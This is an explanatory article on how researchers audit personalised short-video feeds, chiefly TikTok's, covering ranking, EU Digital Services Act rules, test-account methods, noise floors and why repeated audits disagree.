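# Auditing personalised feeds on short-video platforms: why test accounts disagree and what transparency rules require

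## How a short-video feed is chosen and what it means to audit one

TikTok is a short-video app that more than one billion people use every month. It opens on the For You feed, an endless stream of videos that users can watch without following anyone. A recommender, the system that selects and orders the videos, chooses differently for each person, so someone who wants to know what the feed shows to teenagers, or to voters in the week before an election, cannot find out just by opening the app.

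Researchers get around this by testing the feed, typically by running their own accounts, making them behave in set ways and recording which videos arrive. The results are often hard to interpret. Accounts with the same set-up receive different videos, and studies of the same question sometimes reach opposite answers. The way the feed is chosen helps explain why.

### From behaviour to a ranked stream

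In *Introduction to the TikTok recommendation system*, TikTok describes how it chooses videos for a feed. The recommender first retrieves many candidate videos that have already passed moderation. For each one, it estimates how likely the user is to take actions such as finishing the video, skipping it, liking it, sharing it, following its author or marking it "Not Interested". It combines these estimates into one score per video and sorts the videos by score. A similarity check replaces some of the top-ranked videos if they resemble each other too closely, for instance because they use the same sound. The feed must also include creators from the user's region and exclude videos from account holders under 16.

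TikTok's outline leaves out how the recommender combines the estimates, and that step matters a good deal. The simplest method would be a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here each p is the predicted probability of one action and each w is the weight the platform gives that action. For example, the recommender might predict a 60% chance that a user finishes video A and a 1% chance that they like it, compared with 40% and 10% for video B. If both actions have a weight of 1, A ranks first, with a score of 0.61 to B's 0.50. If a like counts five times as much as a finished view, B ranks first, with 0.90 to A's 0.65. The order changes even though the user and the predictions are the same. An outsider sees only the order and has to guess the predictions and weights.

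The predictions rest on explicit and implicit signals. An explicit signal is a deliberate action such as a like, a follow or a tap on "Not Interested". An implicit signal is behaviour that the platform takes as a sign of interest or disinterest, especially how long someone watches before scrolling on. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested both kinds on accounts they controlled and found that both change the feed. One account searched for cooking videos and then watched every cooking video it was shown. Of its next 200 videos, 89 were cooking videos, compared with 17 for an account that skipped everything. Skipping is also a signal, so scrolling through a feed influences it. For one check, the researchers avoided this by requesting an account's next 200 videos directly from TikTok's servers, without watching or skipping any of them.

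A feed depends partly on factors other than what its user watches. TikTok lists the user's region, device language and operating system, along with features of each video such as its length, hashtags and time of posting. The list, which TikTok calls non-exhaustive, includes neither gender nor age, although TikTok does withhold overtly mature content from the accounts of users aged 13 to 17. Other users' behaviour also matters, so an account's feed can change even when the account does nothing new. If two users have engaged with the same two videos and one of them engages with a third, the recommender may predict that the other will like it too.

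A new account has no history. TikTok (2023) explains that ranking starts from the interests a new user expresses and adjusts from there. To find out what else the user might like, the recommender mixes videos that match known interests with videos that test new ones. Computer scientists call the first "exploitation" and the second "exploration".

A team that included Franziska Roesner of the University of Washington tried to measure how much of the TikTok feed explores new interests and how much exploits known ones (UW News, 2024). They collected 9.2 million recommendations from 347 real users and labelled a video as exploration if nothing, such as a similar hashtag or the same creator, linked it to videos the user had seen before. By that measure, 30% to 50% of the first 1,000 videos exploited known interests. This is a useful first estimate, but the labels came from the researchers, not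 from TikTok. A video recommended because similar users liked it might share no hashtag with anything in the person's history. It would then count as exploration, even though the similar users' likes were good evidence that the person would like it too.

TikTok's feed also no longer has the same provider everywhere. TikTok USDS Joint Venture, a new entity with non-Chinese investors, became the platform's US provider on 22 January 2026, according to its filing with California's attorney general. Fortune (2026) reported that the venture would review the app's code and set moderation policies for US users. In an announcement carried by the investment firm Silver Lake, the venture also committed to retraining, testing and updating the recommender on US user data. US results from 2024 may therefore be a poor guide to the US feed of late 2026, and differences between US and European studies may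 now reflect two separately trained systems.

Instagram Reels, from Meta, and YouTube Shorts, from Google, work in a broadly similar way, with a recommender that fills a stream of short videos by predicting what each viewer will engage with. Researchers have audited both less than TikTok. YouTube as a whole has had more attention, but often for its older features. *Empire Amplifier (2026)*, for example, used automated accounts in Kyrgyzstan to record recommendations from YouTube's homepage, search results, autoplay and sidebar, but did not treat the Shorts feed as a separate source. Most of the evidence on short-video feeds is about TikTok, and it would be risky to assume that the numbers also apply to Reels or Shorts.

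### The Digital Services Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, is the EU regulation that sets duties for online platforms. It applies to any platform that offers its services in the EU, wherever the company is based. The strictest duties, which include assessing risks and sharing data with researchers, apply to very large online platforms, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, designates from those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. (TikTok reported 178 million for the second half of 2025, according to Social Media Today.) Only the Commission can enforce these extra duties, and it can also enforce the rest of the regulation against the same platforms. Smaller platforms answer to national authorities, with a Digital Services Coordinator in each member state. The maximum fine is 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.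 The Commission's list of the largest services includes some run by Meta and Google, and grew in August 2026 to include Reddit and Roblox (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026).

The weighting of signals is now in dispute under this law. On 6 November 2026 the European Commission said, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, that the feed draws users into "rabbit holes" by showing them more of a type of content the more they interact with it, including videos about sadness, isolation or body image. Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, reported for the Associated Press that the Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to users' explicit preferences and stop relying on viewing time, which would mean changing the w's in the sum above. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and can still respond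 before the Commission makes a final decision. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, notes that the findings also matter for other very large platforms with similar feeds.

### Three things called an audit

The word "audit" covers three quite different activities here, and news coverage does not always keep them apart.

In a research audit, outsiders study a platform's behaviour without its cooperation or access to the recommender's code or weights. *The DSA's Blind Spot (2026)*, itself a research audit of advertising on TikTok, explains that researchers feed the system controlled interactions and infer its properties from patterns in the recommendations it returns. The paper also acknowledges that results in the field can be hard to reproduce and may hold only for a short time.

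An independent audit checks a platform's compliance with the DSA. Under Article 37, every very large online platform must undergo one at least once a year and pay for it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2023), which sets the rules for these audits, defines the auditor as an organisation contracted by the audited company. The auditor gets access to data and premises that no research auditor has, then gives an opinion on whether the platform met its obligations: "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Even a positive opinion does not measure what a particular user saw.

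Under Article 69 of the DSA, the Commission can inspect a very large platform by entering its premises, copying its records and demanding explanations of its algorithms. Under Article 72, it can also order access to databases and algorithms for monitoring. A company that refuses to submit to an inspection risks a separate fine of up to 1% of its annual income or turnover. In principle, the Commission can look up the weights that a research auditor has to infer, though it may use the data only to monitor and assess compliance with the DSA.

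### Five ways of gathering evidence

Scraping means using software to collect what a website or app displays, or the data that passes between the app and the platform's servers. Kaplan and colleagues intercepted the traffic of their own copies of the TikTok app to identify each video, then collected details such as play count from its public web page. Scraping records what the platform serves, so researchers often combine it with one of the other methods.

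Official research interfaces let researchers request data from a platform, usually through a program that sends queries and receives records. The DSA requires very large platforms to give qualifying researchers access to data that is already public on the service. It also requires them to share some non-public data with vetted researchers, whom a Digital Services Coordinator has approved for a stated project. In both cases, researchers depend on the platform to provide complete data.

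Researchers run test accounts, known in the literature as sock puppets, to imitate users. A study usually pairs them with control accounts, which differ only in the factor under study. If one account watches fitness videos to the end, its control skips them, and everything else is equal, a difference between their feeds that exceeds ordinary random variation suggests that the watching affected the feed.

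Researchers apply the same idea to the search bar with fixed queries. They send identical words from different accounts or places, or on different days, and compare the ranked results. Because they choose the exact words the platform responds to, the results are easier to compare than those of a feed, which starts without any request. However, this method only tests search, and a platform may rank search results very differently from its feed.

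In data donation, real users give researchers the record of their own activity, usually after requesting it from the platform under data-protection law. The study that UW News described used data donated by 347 TikTok users. Roesner said the files were not complete enough to answer all of the team's questions. The researchers could not fill the gaps because the platform decides what goes into the download.

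Two properties separate these methods: whether the researcher controls the input, meaning what the platform responds to, and whether real people come into view.

| Method | Does the researcher control the input? | Does the researcher observe real people? |
|---|---|---|
| Scraping | No; only the choice of what to collect | Their public posts and totals such as play counts, but not their feeds |
| Official research interface | No; only the request for data | Yes, through records the platform supplies; public data does not reveal their feeds |
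| Test accounts | Yes, for the account's settings and behaviour | No |
| Fixed search queries | Yes, for the wording, account, place and time | No, unless volunteers send the queries |
| Data donation | No | Yes, including what the platform showed them |

No row in the table combines full control with real people, and this is the main difficulty of the field. A test account can isolate the effect of a single action, but it does not behave like a real user. Kaplan and colleagues say they did not try to reproduce human behaviour. Donated data comes from real users, but it is harder to isolate the effect of one action because many factors vary together. For example, people who follow many accounts may also watch longer, live elsewhere and open the app at other hours.

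### When two feeds differ

Roesner told UW News that scrolling quickly past a video did not seem to affect the recommendations as much in the donated data. When Kaplan and colleagues made test accounts skip every cooking video, the share of cooking videos in their feeds was roughly half that of accounts that kept watching them. The two results may be compatible, since real users skip inconsistently while the test accounts skipped without exception. The recommender may also have changed in the two years or so between the studies.

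The same uncertainty applies to any comparison of feeds, even between two accounts in a single study. A difference may come from chance, the user's attributes, the user's behaviour, the supply of videos or the audit method, and auditors have to consider these sources before treating it as evidence of anything. Some variation is random, and Kaplan and colleagues did not expect identical feeds even from accounts they had given identical histories. The accounts may differ in region or declared age, or one may have lingered on a video that the other skipped. More cooking videos may have been in circulation on the day one of them ran. The method can also affect the results. Kaplan and colleagues used a language model to label videos by topic, and in their validation test it missed about one cooking video in five. Earlier audits mostly used TikTok's website, although around two thirds of TikTok's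 traffic comes from mobile devices, and it is unknown whether the recommender behaves the same way on both.

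## How an audit with test accounts is built

Researchers who build an audit with test accounts make many small decisions, such as how to create the accounts and how long to watch each video, and any of these can change the result.

Kaplan and colleagues studied whether TikTok users can get rid of a topic they no longer want to see. Their experiments had three phases of 200 videos each. An account first shows interest in a topic. Copies of that account then signal lost interest, either by skipping videos on the topic or by marking them "Not Interested". Finally, some of the copies start watching the topic again. The researchers published the results in May 2026 but ran the experiments in March and April 2025, before TikTok's US provider changed.

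The researchers chose cooking, fitness and sports betting because the topics differ in how common they are and how much harm they might do. Cooking and fitness videos are very common on TikTok, while betting videos are rarer. The length of each phase was a compromise. With fewer than 200 videos per phase, real differences would be hard to tell from chance, but a longer run of negative signals might have left no videos on the topic for the last phase.

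Rare topics are hard to audit because an account cannot show interest in videos it never receives. For *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) tried a broader range of topics before settling on gaming and food, which were common enough to produce sufficient data. Findings about popular topics may not hold for the rarer, more harmful ones that worry regulators.

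### Creating accounts and removing traces

A new account is of little use if TikTok can link it to an old one. Phones carry an advertising ID, a code that identifies the device to advertisers, and the TikTok app stores its own data. Kaplan and colleagues reset both before creating the six new accounts for each run. They registered with random email addresses, skipped TikTok's question about their interests and denied the app access to the phone's contacts. Instead of physical phones, they used emulators, programs that imitate Android devices on a computer.

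*From Scroll to Sale* (Sabri, Mai and colleagues, 2026) used 12 real phones to study advertising on TikTok. The researchers deleted the app's data and reset the advertising ID between accounts. TikTok blocked one phone from following other users, and new accounts on that phone could not follow anyone either, so the researchers had to drop following from the study. If a block can carry over to new accounts despite these resets, other information might too.

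Location is another trace. *Empire Amplifier* ran all its YouTube test accounts on machines in Kyrgyzstan, the country it studied, and used each account only once. Many teams instead use a proxy server, an intermediary computer that makes an account appear to be somewhere else. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) found that some of its proxies were not in the country the provider had indicated. The team suspects that this helped TikTok detect its accounts. TikTok banned five towards the end of the study and 15 more afterwards, and in Italy it banned accounts so quickly that the team could not run the audit there.

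Researchers also have to decide how to indicate traits such as a user's age and gender to TikTok. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, the only sign of age was the date of birth given at registration. Sabri and colleagues found no direct way to enter a gender when creating an account, so they used names such as Jacob and Emily. If accounts with male and female names receive similar feeds, it may only mean that TikTok does not infer gender from names.

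### Website or mobile app

TikTok's website is easier to automate than its app. Mosnar and colleagues used the website in January and February 2025, then requested their accounts' data under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, to check what TikTok had recorded. The viewing history matched almost exactly, but likes and follows were missing for most accounts. The team found the same gap for ordinary accounts that people used only through the website, while likes and follows made in the app appeared as expected.

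Mosnar and colleagues had found that watching a video affected the feed more than liking it or following its creator, whereas earlier audits had found following to be the strongest signal. If TikTok's recommender never received the likes and follows, the comparison is weak evidence of their effect in the app. The missing records do not prove that it never received them, since the recommender might use actions that TikTok leaves out of the download. But anyone who tests likes through the website should check whether they register.

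Auditing the app poses a different problem, identifying the videos. The "Share" menu provides a video's address, but TikTok might treat opening that menu as a sign of interest. Kaplan and colleagues avoided the menu by intercepting the app's traffic, while Sabri and colleagues took screenshots. Screenshots send no signal to TikTok, but they provide much less information about each video.

### Giving an account an interest

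Seeding gives a new account a history that signals an interest. In Kaplan and colleagues' study, an account searched for its topic and watched the first 25 results, then watched every video on the topic in its feed to the end. Cooking and sports betting each reached 44.5% of the feed, and fitness reached 38%. For the baseline account, which skipped every video, cooking made up 8.5% of the feed, and fitness and betting made up 1.5% each.

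The researchers ran this phase only once per topic, so each of the three higher figures comes from a single account. The gap between 38% and 44.5% is 13 videos, too few to conclude that TikTok personalises fitness less strongly. The gaps between the seeded accounts and the baseline are much larger and harder to explain by chance.

Whether an audit finds any personalisation can depend on how its test accounts show interest. For *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, Yan and Wu (2026) wanted accounts that TikTok would treat as left- or right-leaning. In a pilot, accounts watched large numbers of partisan videos, but this produced little political personalisation. Yan and Wu then had each account search for five partisan channels, such as Fox News or MSNBC, and watch ten videos from each, every day for three days. This worked for most accounts. Yan and Wu think searching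 for a channel by name is a clearer signal than watching its videos.

Watching alone may still be enough for other topics. In a separate check, Kaplan and colleagues had an account watch cooking videos from its feed without searching first, and its feed filled with cooking too. The two studies also differed in other ways, including whether they used the website or the app, so the topic may not be the whole explanation.

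Yan and Wu also tested whether the seeding had worked. An account passed if more than 35% of its recommended videos were political and more of them matched its intended leaning than the opposite one. Seventeen of 20 accounts passed, four of them after extra days of training, and they excluded the other three. Excluding failed accounts makes sense when studying how comment sections differ between accounts that TikTok already treats as partisan, but it would be a mistake when studying how readily TikTok personalises politics, because it removes the accounts for which personalisation was weak.

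### Deciding what to watch and for how long

After seeding, the account needs a rule for responding to each video. Kaplan and colleagues' accounts skipped videos after 0.2 to 2 seconds. Baumann and colleagues' accounts watched 5% to 10% of each video outside their interests. The average video in their data lasted 79 seconds, so a typical skip took about four to eight seconds. A recommender that relies on viewing time might treat these two skips differently.

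The positive signals differed even more. When a video matched their interests, Baumann and colleagues' accounts liked it, rewatched it up to three times and followed its creator. Gaming made up 67.4% of the videos that the gaming accounts received, and food made up 52.3% for the food accounts. The food figure is not directly comparable with Kaplan and colleagues' 44.5% for cooking, because Baumann and colleagues sent three positive signals at once and typically ran each account for about 3,000 videos. Their design shows how heavily a feed can favour an interest when a user is very enthusiastic, but not which of the three actions was responsible.

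Mosnar and colleagues varied only viewing time. Their accounts watched videos with certain hashtags for 50%, 200% or 400% of their length, with anything above 100% meaning a replay, and other videos for 25% or 100%. Watching half of a video had little effect, and watching it twice had only slightly more effect than watching it once. Watching it four times had a strong effect. Earlier audits had found that watching more than 75% of a video added little, but Mosnar and colleagues point out that some accounts in those audits had watched videos of interest for a smaller share of their length than irrelevant ones. If viewing time signals interest, those accounts signalled more interest in the irrelevant videos, which the researchers did not intend.

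A fixed rule is easy to describe and repeat, but no real user follows one. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) had a language model decide whether to like each post on the social network X, follow its author, read the replies or ignore the post. They gave the model a persona with details such as age and political views. Using a model makes the behaviour more varied, but it also makes it harder to work out which action changed the feed.

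### Classifying videos by hashtag or language model

A test account can only watch cooking videos if its software can recognise them, usually within a second or two. Mosnar and colleagues used a list of hashtags, such as "foodie", "gaming" and "puppy". Matching hashtags takes little computing power, and another team can apply exactly the same list. It fails when a video has no hashtags or only ones missing from the list. Some creators use code words to avoid having their videos suppressed, so hashtags may work worst for sensitive topics.

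For these reasons, Kaplan and colleagues used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, to label each video as on or off the topic. They gave it the video's description and hashtags, related search terms suggested by TikTok, and the uploader's name and profile text.

To test the model, the researchers collected 150 videos per topic through TikTok's search and another 150 at random from the feed, then compared the model's labels with the majority view of four human raters. When the model labelled a video as cooking, the raters agreed 96.6% of the time. It missed about one in five cooking videos, compared with 11.5% of fitness videos and 8.5% of betting videos.

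The classifier's misses affect both the count and the feed. Suppose a feed contains 100 cooking videos and the classifier recognises 79 of them. The researchers then undercount cooking by 21 videos. An account set up to imitate a cooking fan also skips those 21, which signals disinterest to TikTok.

The human raters saw the same text as the model, so their agreement only shows that the model read the text much as a person would. If a cooking video has the caption "wait for it" and no hashtags, both are likely to get the topic wrong. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) found in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* that adding audio transcripts to the text they gave their language model can help. Baumann and colleagues, who also used GPT-3.5 Turbo, excluded videos without descriptions or hashtags from their analysis. This removed about 12% of the 128,148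 videos their accounts had processed, which could skew the results if such videos are more common in some topics than in others.

### Choosing a control account

Even a control account has to do something when a video appears, and neither skipping it nor watching it to the end is neutral. Kaplan and colleagues' baseline accounts skipped every video, which signals a lack of interest in everything. In most of Mosnar and colleagues' tests, the control accounts watched every video to the end, which signals interest in everything.

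Baumann and colleagues planned to use accounts with no interests as a baseline, but TikTok removed those accounts, so the researchers used two other baselines. The first was the share of videos matching an account's interest before TikTok began to recommend noticeably more of them. The second was how often the topic appeared for accounts with a different interest, such as how much food content the gaming accounts received. This second baseline may be too low, because gaming filled most of those accounts' feeds and left less room for other topics. In the first five gaming runs, food made up only 2.3% to 3.6% of videos, while cooking alone made up 8.5% for Kaplan and colleagues' baseline account. The studies took place at different times and defined the topics differently, so this comparison is only weak evidence that the second baseline could make the amplification look larger than it was.

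Some factors are hard to vary without changing others. Sabri and colleagues compared three phone models, using price to represent the owner's income, but the phones also differed in age and, in one case, manufacturer. If the cheapest phone receives more advertisements, its price is only one possible reason. The researchers ran two copies of every account to help separate the effects they were studying from random variation.

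When the factor is a user's age, gender or location, it is easy to change behaviour as well by mistake. If researchers make an "older" account watch gardening and a "younger" one watch gaming, the feeds will differ even if TikTok ignores age. Morosini and colleagues define the effect they want to measure as:

Δ = E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π]

Here Y is an outcome, such as the share of political posts in the feed, and E means its expected value. The attribute's two values are s₁ and s₀, such as declared ages of 55 and 25. The rule that governs the account's behaviour is π, and it is the same on both sides. In the gardening example, π would differ between the accounts, so the result would mix the effect of age with the effect of viewing habits. To avoid this, the researchers gave each of 14 personas to 80 accounts and varied only the age, gender or location that X could see. The accounts may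 still act differently, because the same rule can lead to different actions once the feeds diverge.

### Copying an account's history

To vary an account's behaviour while holding its history constant, Kaplan and colleagues recorded which feed videos an account had watched or skipped and had TikTok register the same history for several new accounts. These accounts could then respond to the next 200 videos in different ways.

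A check of the method compared an original account with four copies and three new accounts. The copies received about as much cooking content as the original and much more than the new accounts. However, the method cannot copy searches or the videos watched from search results. The original account in this check had not used search, but the accounts in the main experiment had, so their copies lacked the 25 videos from the seeding stage. The check therefore does not establish that those copies matched their originals. This matters less when comparing copies with each other, since they all lack the same videos.

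The researchers first used six copies of the cooking account to test the signals of disinterest. Two kept watching cooking videos, two skipped them and two marked them "Not Interested". Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for the pair that kept watching, 16% for the pair that skipped and 4.75% for the pair that used the button. That last share was statistically indistinguishable from the baseline.

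The accounts that used the button watched each cooking video before marking it, so they sent a positive signal and then a negative one. The skipping accounts sent only a negative signal. The button's effect is therefore clearest when these accounts are compared with the ones that kept watching, which treated cooking videos the same way but never pressed the button. Compared with those accounts, pressing the button cut the share of cooking videos by 84%. The button might work better if pressed straight away, but the study did not test this.

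### Choosing an outcome measure

Kaplan and colleagues used the share of videos on a topic as their outcome measure. This measure is easy to understand but depends on the classifier. Other measures do not require researchers to choose a topic, but they can be harder to interpret.

Mosnar and colleagues used two of these. One was popularity, measured by play count. As a feed becomes more personal, it should contain more niche videos, so the average play count should fall. The other was how similar the hashtags were in two sets of videos, measured by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of hashtags the sets share divided by the number of distinct hashtags in both together. If two videos have ten distinct hashtags between them and share two, their similarity is 20%. The researchers also tried a looser rule that counts any match as 100%, even a partial one such as "cat" and "cutecat".

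The two measures led to opposite conclusions about which signals personalised the feed. When accounts liked or followed at random, the average play count fell by 67% between the first and last 125 videos, compared with 18% for their controls. When accounts watched random videos for longer, it fell by 2%, compared with 38% for their controls. Judged by play counts, likes and follows therefore seemed to personalise the feed and longer watching did not. By the looser hashtag measure, longer watching made feeds less similar to those of the control accounts, as one would expect from personalisation, while random likes made them more similar. If the platform never registered the likes and follows, they may not have caused the large fall in play counts.

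### Fifteen runs with the same histories

After the cooking test, Kaplan and colleagues compared skipping videos with pressing the "Not Interested" button in five runs for each topic. In each run, two copied accounts skipped and two pressed the button. In the last phase, one account from each pair started watching the topic again while the other continued as before. The researchers called it a "relapse" if the account that resumed watching then received significantly more videos on the topic than its partner.

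| Topic | Runs in which "Not Interested" reduced the topic more than skipping | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Skipping and pressing the button did not differ significantly in five of the fifteen runs. All the accounts for a topic had copied the same viewing history, so different past interests cannot explain why the button did better than skipping in some runs but not in others. The accounts ran at the same time, so a change in the supply of videos cannot easily explain the lack of a difference within a run either. Random variation between feeds may have hidden a real difference, or skipping may already have removed so much of the topic that the button could remove little more. A team that did only one run per topic could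 easily have concluded that the button was no better than skipping.

Relapses occurred in 11 of 15 runs after skipping and in 5 of 15 after "Not Interested". Levi Kaplan told Northeastern Global News (2026) that the button is generally better than swiping past a video and that people should use it, although unwanted content may still dominate their feeds. TikTok had not responded to the outlet's request for comment by publication.

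Accounts that had pressed the button may have relapsed less often because they usually received fewer videos on the topic, rather than because TikTok takes the button press into account for longer. An account can resume watching a topic only if some videos on it still appear. The same might explain why sports betting, the rarest topic, returned least often. It is also unclear how much the old interest contributed to any of the relapses, because a feed should respond when an account starts watching cooking videos, whether or not it has watched them before. To measure the effect of the old interest, the researchers would have needed another control account, with no history of watching the topic, that began watching it at the same time.

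## Why identical accounts see different videos and repeated audits fail to agree

Two new TikTok accounts with the same settings still receive different videos, even when they watch every video in the same way at the same time. The size of this difference is the noise floor. Auditors need to measure it first, because a difference between two feeds means little unless it exceeds the noise floor.

### Measuring the noise floor

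Researchers measure the noise floor by running pairs of accounts that do exactly the same thing. Boeker and Urman did this in the summer of 2021 with eleven pairs on TikTok's website (*An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, 2022). Each pair scrolled through the feed side by side about 20 times, seeing roughly 90 or 150 posts each time. On average, 66% to 70% of the posts differed, as did around 59% of the hashtags.

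Identical accounts therefore shared about a third of their posts, which is a lot for a platform of this size. Steel, Ruths and colleagues estimated in *Just Another Hour on TikTok* (2025) that users published 269 million posts in a single day. Two accounts that each received 1,000 random posts from that day would have less than a 1% chance of sharing one. TikTok must have filled the new accounts' feeds from a far smaller pool. Boeker and Urman noticed that the feeds began with popular posts, and they think TikTok does this to get a reaction from users it knows nothing about.

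Auditors need to know the range of the noise floor as well as its average, because some identical pairs differ much more than others. When Mosnar and colleagues compared the hashtags in the feeds of control accounts with the same set-up, the average similarity was 11%, but it ranged from 2% to 28%. If an account that likes every cat video had a feed only 5% similar to its control's, that would be less than half the average but still within the range for identical accounts. A team with only one pair of identical accounts would not know that range.

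The noise floor can also change from day to day. Boeker and Urman found that the difference between identical accounts dropped sharply around the end of each week. They assumed that TikTok was updating its software and adjusted their figures by averaging the values just before and after each drop. They had no direct evidence of the updates, and the drops could also have occurred because people post and watch different things at weekends. If the drops had another cause, the adjustment may have hidden part of the normal variation.

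### What counts as similar

Many audits compare feeds by Jaccard similarity, the proportion of all distinct items that two sets share:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose one video has the hashtags "cooking", "pasta" and "italy", and another has "pasta" and "baking". They share one of four distinct hashtags, so their similarity is 25%. It is 100% under a looser rule that counts any shared hashtag as a full match.

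Both rules can give odd results. A video with one hashtag and a video with ten can never have a Jaccard similarity above 10%, even if they cover the same subject. Mosnar and colleagues' looser rule also accepts partial matches, so "cat" matches "education". In one of their tests, the control accounts were 25% to 38% similar under the strict rule and around 80% to 90% under the looser one.

Researchers must also choose what to compare. They can count the videos that two feeds share, or they can compare the hashtags of every video in one feed with those of every video in the other and take the average. Suppose two accounts receive the same four videos, and no two of the videos share a hashtag. The feeds have 100% of their videos in common, but their average hashtag similarity is 25%, because there are 16 ways to pair a video from one feed with a video from the other and only four of them pair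 a video with itself.

### Repeating a 2021 audit in 2025

Mosnar and colleagues tested whether the findings of earlier TikTok audits, chiefly Boeker and Urman's, still held. Repeating the work took five months and about nine person-months. They ran 17 scenarios in January and February 2025: one to measure noise, four for location, seven for viewing time, three for likes and two for follows. In each scenario, a control account and a "personalised" account ran at the same time. Each account went through 250 videos in each of four sessions about a day apart, 1,000 in total. In the noise scenario, the two accounts behaved identically.

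| | Boeker and Urman | Mosnar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | June to August 2021 | January and February 2025 |
| Typical length | About 20 runs of 90 or 150 posts, two a day | Four sessions of 250 videos, one a day |
| Reported similarity of identical accounts | About 35% | About 10% |
| Strongest signal | Following | Watching |
| Next strongest | Watching, just ahead of liking | Following |

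The fall in similarity from 35% to 10% cannot support Mosnar and colleagues' conclusion that TikTok's recommendations had become much more diverse, because the two percentages measure different things. Boeker and Urman's 35% is the share of posts that identical accounts had in common, while the 10% is the average hashtag similarity between the videos in one feed and the videos in another. Mosnar and colleagues also found that the videos within a single account's feed were only about 20% similar to each other, so by their measure even two feeds with exactly the same videos would score only around 20%. Even so, TikTok's feeds may well have become more diverse since 2021.

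In the paper's location test, the strict similarity between control accounts was 25% to 38%, compared with only 10% in the noise scenario, although the accounts in both were in the United States and watched every video to the end. Chance seems unlikely to explain the gap, because the videos in two feeds can hardly be more alike, on average, than the videos within each feed. The researchers may have calculated the higher figures differently, for instance by pooling all the hashtags in each feed before comparing them. They do not explain the gap, so neither figure is a safe noise floor for another study.

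### Watching, liking and following

The two studies disagreed most clearly about following. In 2021, following a creator had the largest effect on the feed. The share of posts that differed between the two accounts in a pair grew by an average of 1.59 percentage points per run when one of them followed creators, compared with 0.59 points for identical pairs. The increase was 0.98 points for watching some videos longer and 0.92 points for liking. These two results were so close that their order depended on which runs Boeker and Urman included. Liking had the larger effect in the shorter runs alone, and it is ranked second in the paper's abstract but third in its results section.

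In 2025, watching did the most to make feeds differ from those of control accounts. Mosnar and colleagues compared the first 125 videos with the last 125, using the looser hashtag measure. An account's feed became about two percentage points less similar to its control's when it watched random videos for longer, and 1.4 points less similar when it chose videos that matched its interests. Both effects are small, but the control accounts' similarity to each other changed by less than half a point. Liking random videos made feeds about nine points more similar to the controls'. Following also made feeds slightly more similar to the controls', but the feeds of accounts that followed others changed over time, which the researchers took as a sign of personalisation.

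When accounts liked only videos that matched their interests, the share of matching videos in their feeds first fell, then rose and eventually overtook the share for accounts that watched such videos for longer. Mosnar and colleagues suggest that TikTok first explores other topics after a like and later shows more videos that match the interest. They place the turning point at around 1,000 videos, but each account watched only about 1,000 in total, so it is unclear how the later rise was measured.

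All these results are doubtful because the likes and follows missing from TikTok's records may mean that the website had stopped passing such actions to the recommender. Follows seem to have worked in 2021, when accounts that followed creators through the website received more of those creators' posts. The change in ranking might therefore come from a fault in the website, and follows in the app might matter as much as before.

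The two studies largely agree on play counts. In 2021, Boeker and Urman rejected the idea that play counts fall as a feed becomes more personal, because the popularity of posts did not consistently fall faster for active accounts than for their controls. In the 2025 study, average play counts fell by 64% for accounts that liked videos matching set interests or from set creators, and by 66% for their controls. For accounts that watched videos for longer, they fell by 70%, compared with 64% for controls. A fall in play counts is therefore poor evidence of personalisation on its own, because most of it also happens to accounts that show no particular interest.

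### Causes of disagreement

Some disagreement between audits reflects real changes in what TikTok shows. For instance, its recommender can explore new interests in bursts. Pecher and colleagues followed accounts interested in US politics for 15 days. Videos on the topic usually made up 60% to 80% of their feeds, but towards the end of days three and six, their share fell to about 20%. A team that measured only on one of those days could have concluded that TikTok barely personalises political content.

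The supply of videos changes too. One of Boeker and Urman's test accounts had "euro2020" among its interests, after that summer's football tournament. Few new videos would have matched it in 2025, so Mosnar and colleagues updated the list of interests. Even audits a few days apart can differ because other videos have become popular. Pecher and colleagues saw political videos suddenly increase at the same times for accounts with opposing political interests, which suggests a shared cause such as a news event.

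Changes to the platform can force researchers to change the audit. In 2025, about one video in four was an advertisement and one in 20 was a livestream, much more than in the earlier studies. Mosnar and colleagues limited viewing to two minutes so that an account would not get stuck on a livestream. The code of TikTok's web pages also differed between countries and changed several times during the study, so the researchers had to keep adapting their software.

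Repeated audits also fail to agree because of how researchers document their work. Boeker and Urman had published their code, but Mosnar and colleagues had to reconstruct missing parts, such as the structure of the database. The link to the code for another study they wanted to repeat did not work. Some papers left out details such as how long an account watched each video, and some descriptions did not match the code. The team also lacked the videos that earlier accounts had received, so it could not tell whether the recommender had changed or only the supply of videos.

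Bans and faulty proxy servers can also mean that accounts researchers believe to be identical are not. If one account's proxy is in another country, the pair differs in location. If TikTok suspects that one account is automated, it may restrict that account before banning it, and its feed may no longer be comparable with its partner's. Most of the 15 accounts that TikTok banned after Mosnar and colleagues' study belonged to scenarios in which accounts only watched videos. Losing more accounts from some scenarios than from others can distort a comparison between signals, particularly when each scenario has only one or two pairs.

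Pecher and colleagues, who work at the same institute as Mosnar's team, later ran 68 accounts through TikTok's website, and none were banned. It is hard to know why, since the two studies differed in timing, countries and behaviour.

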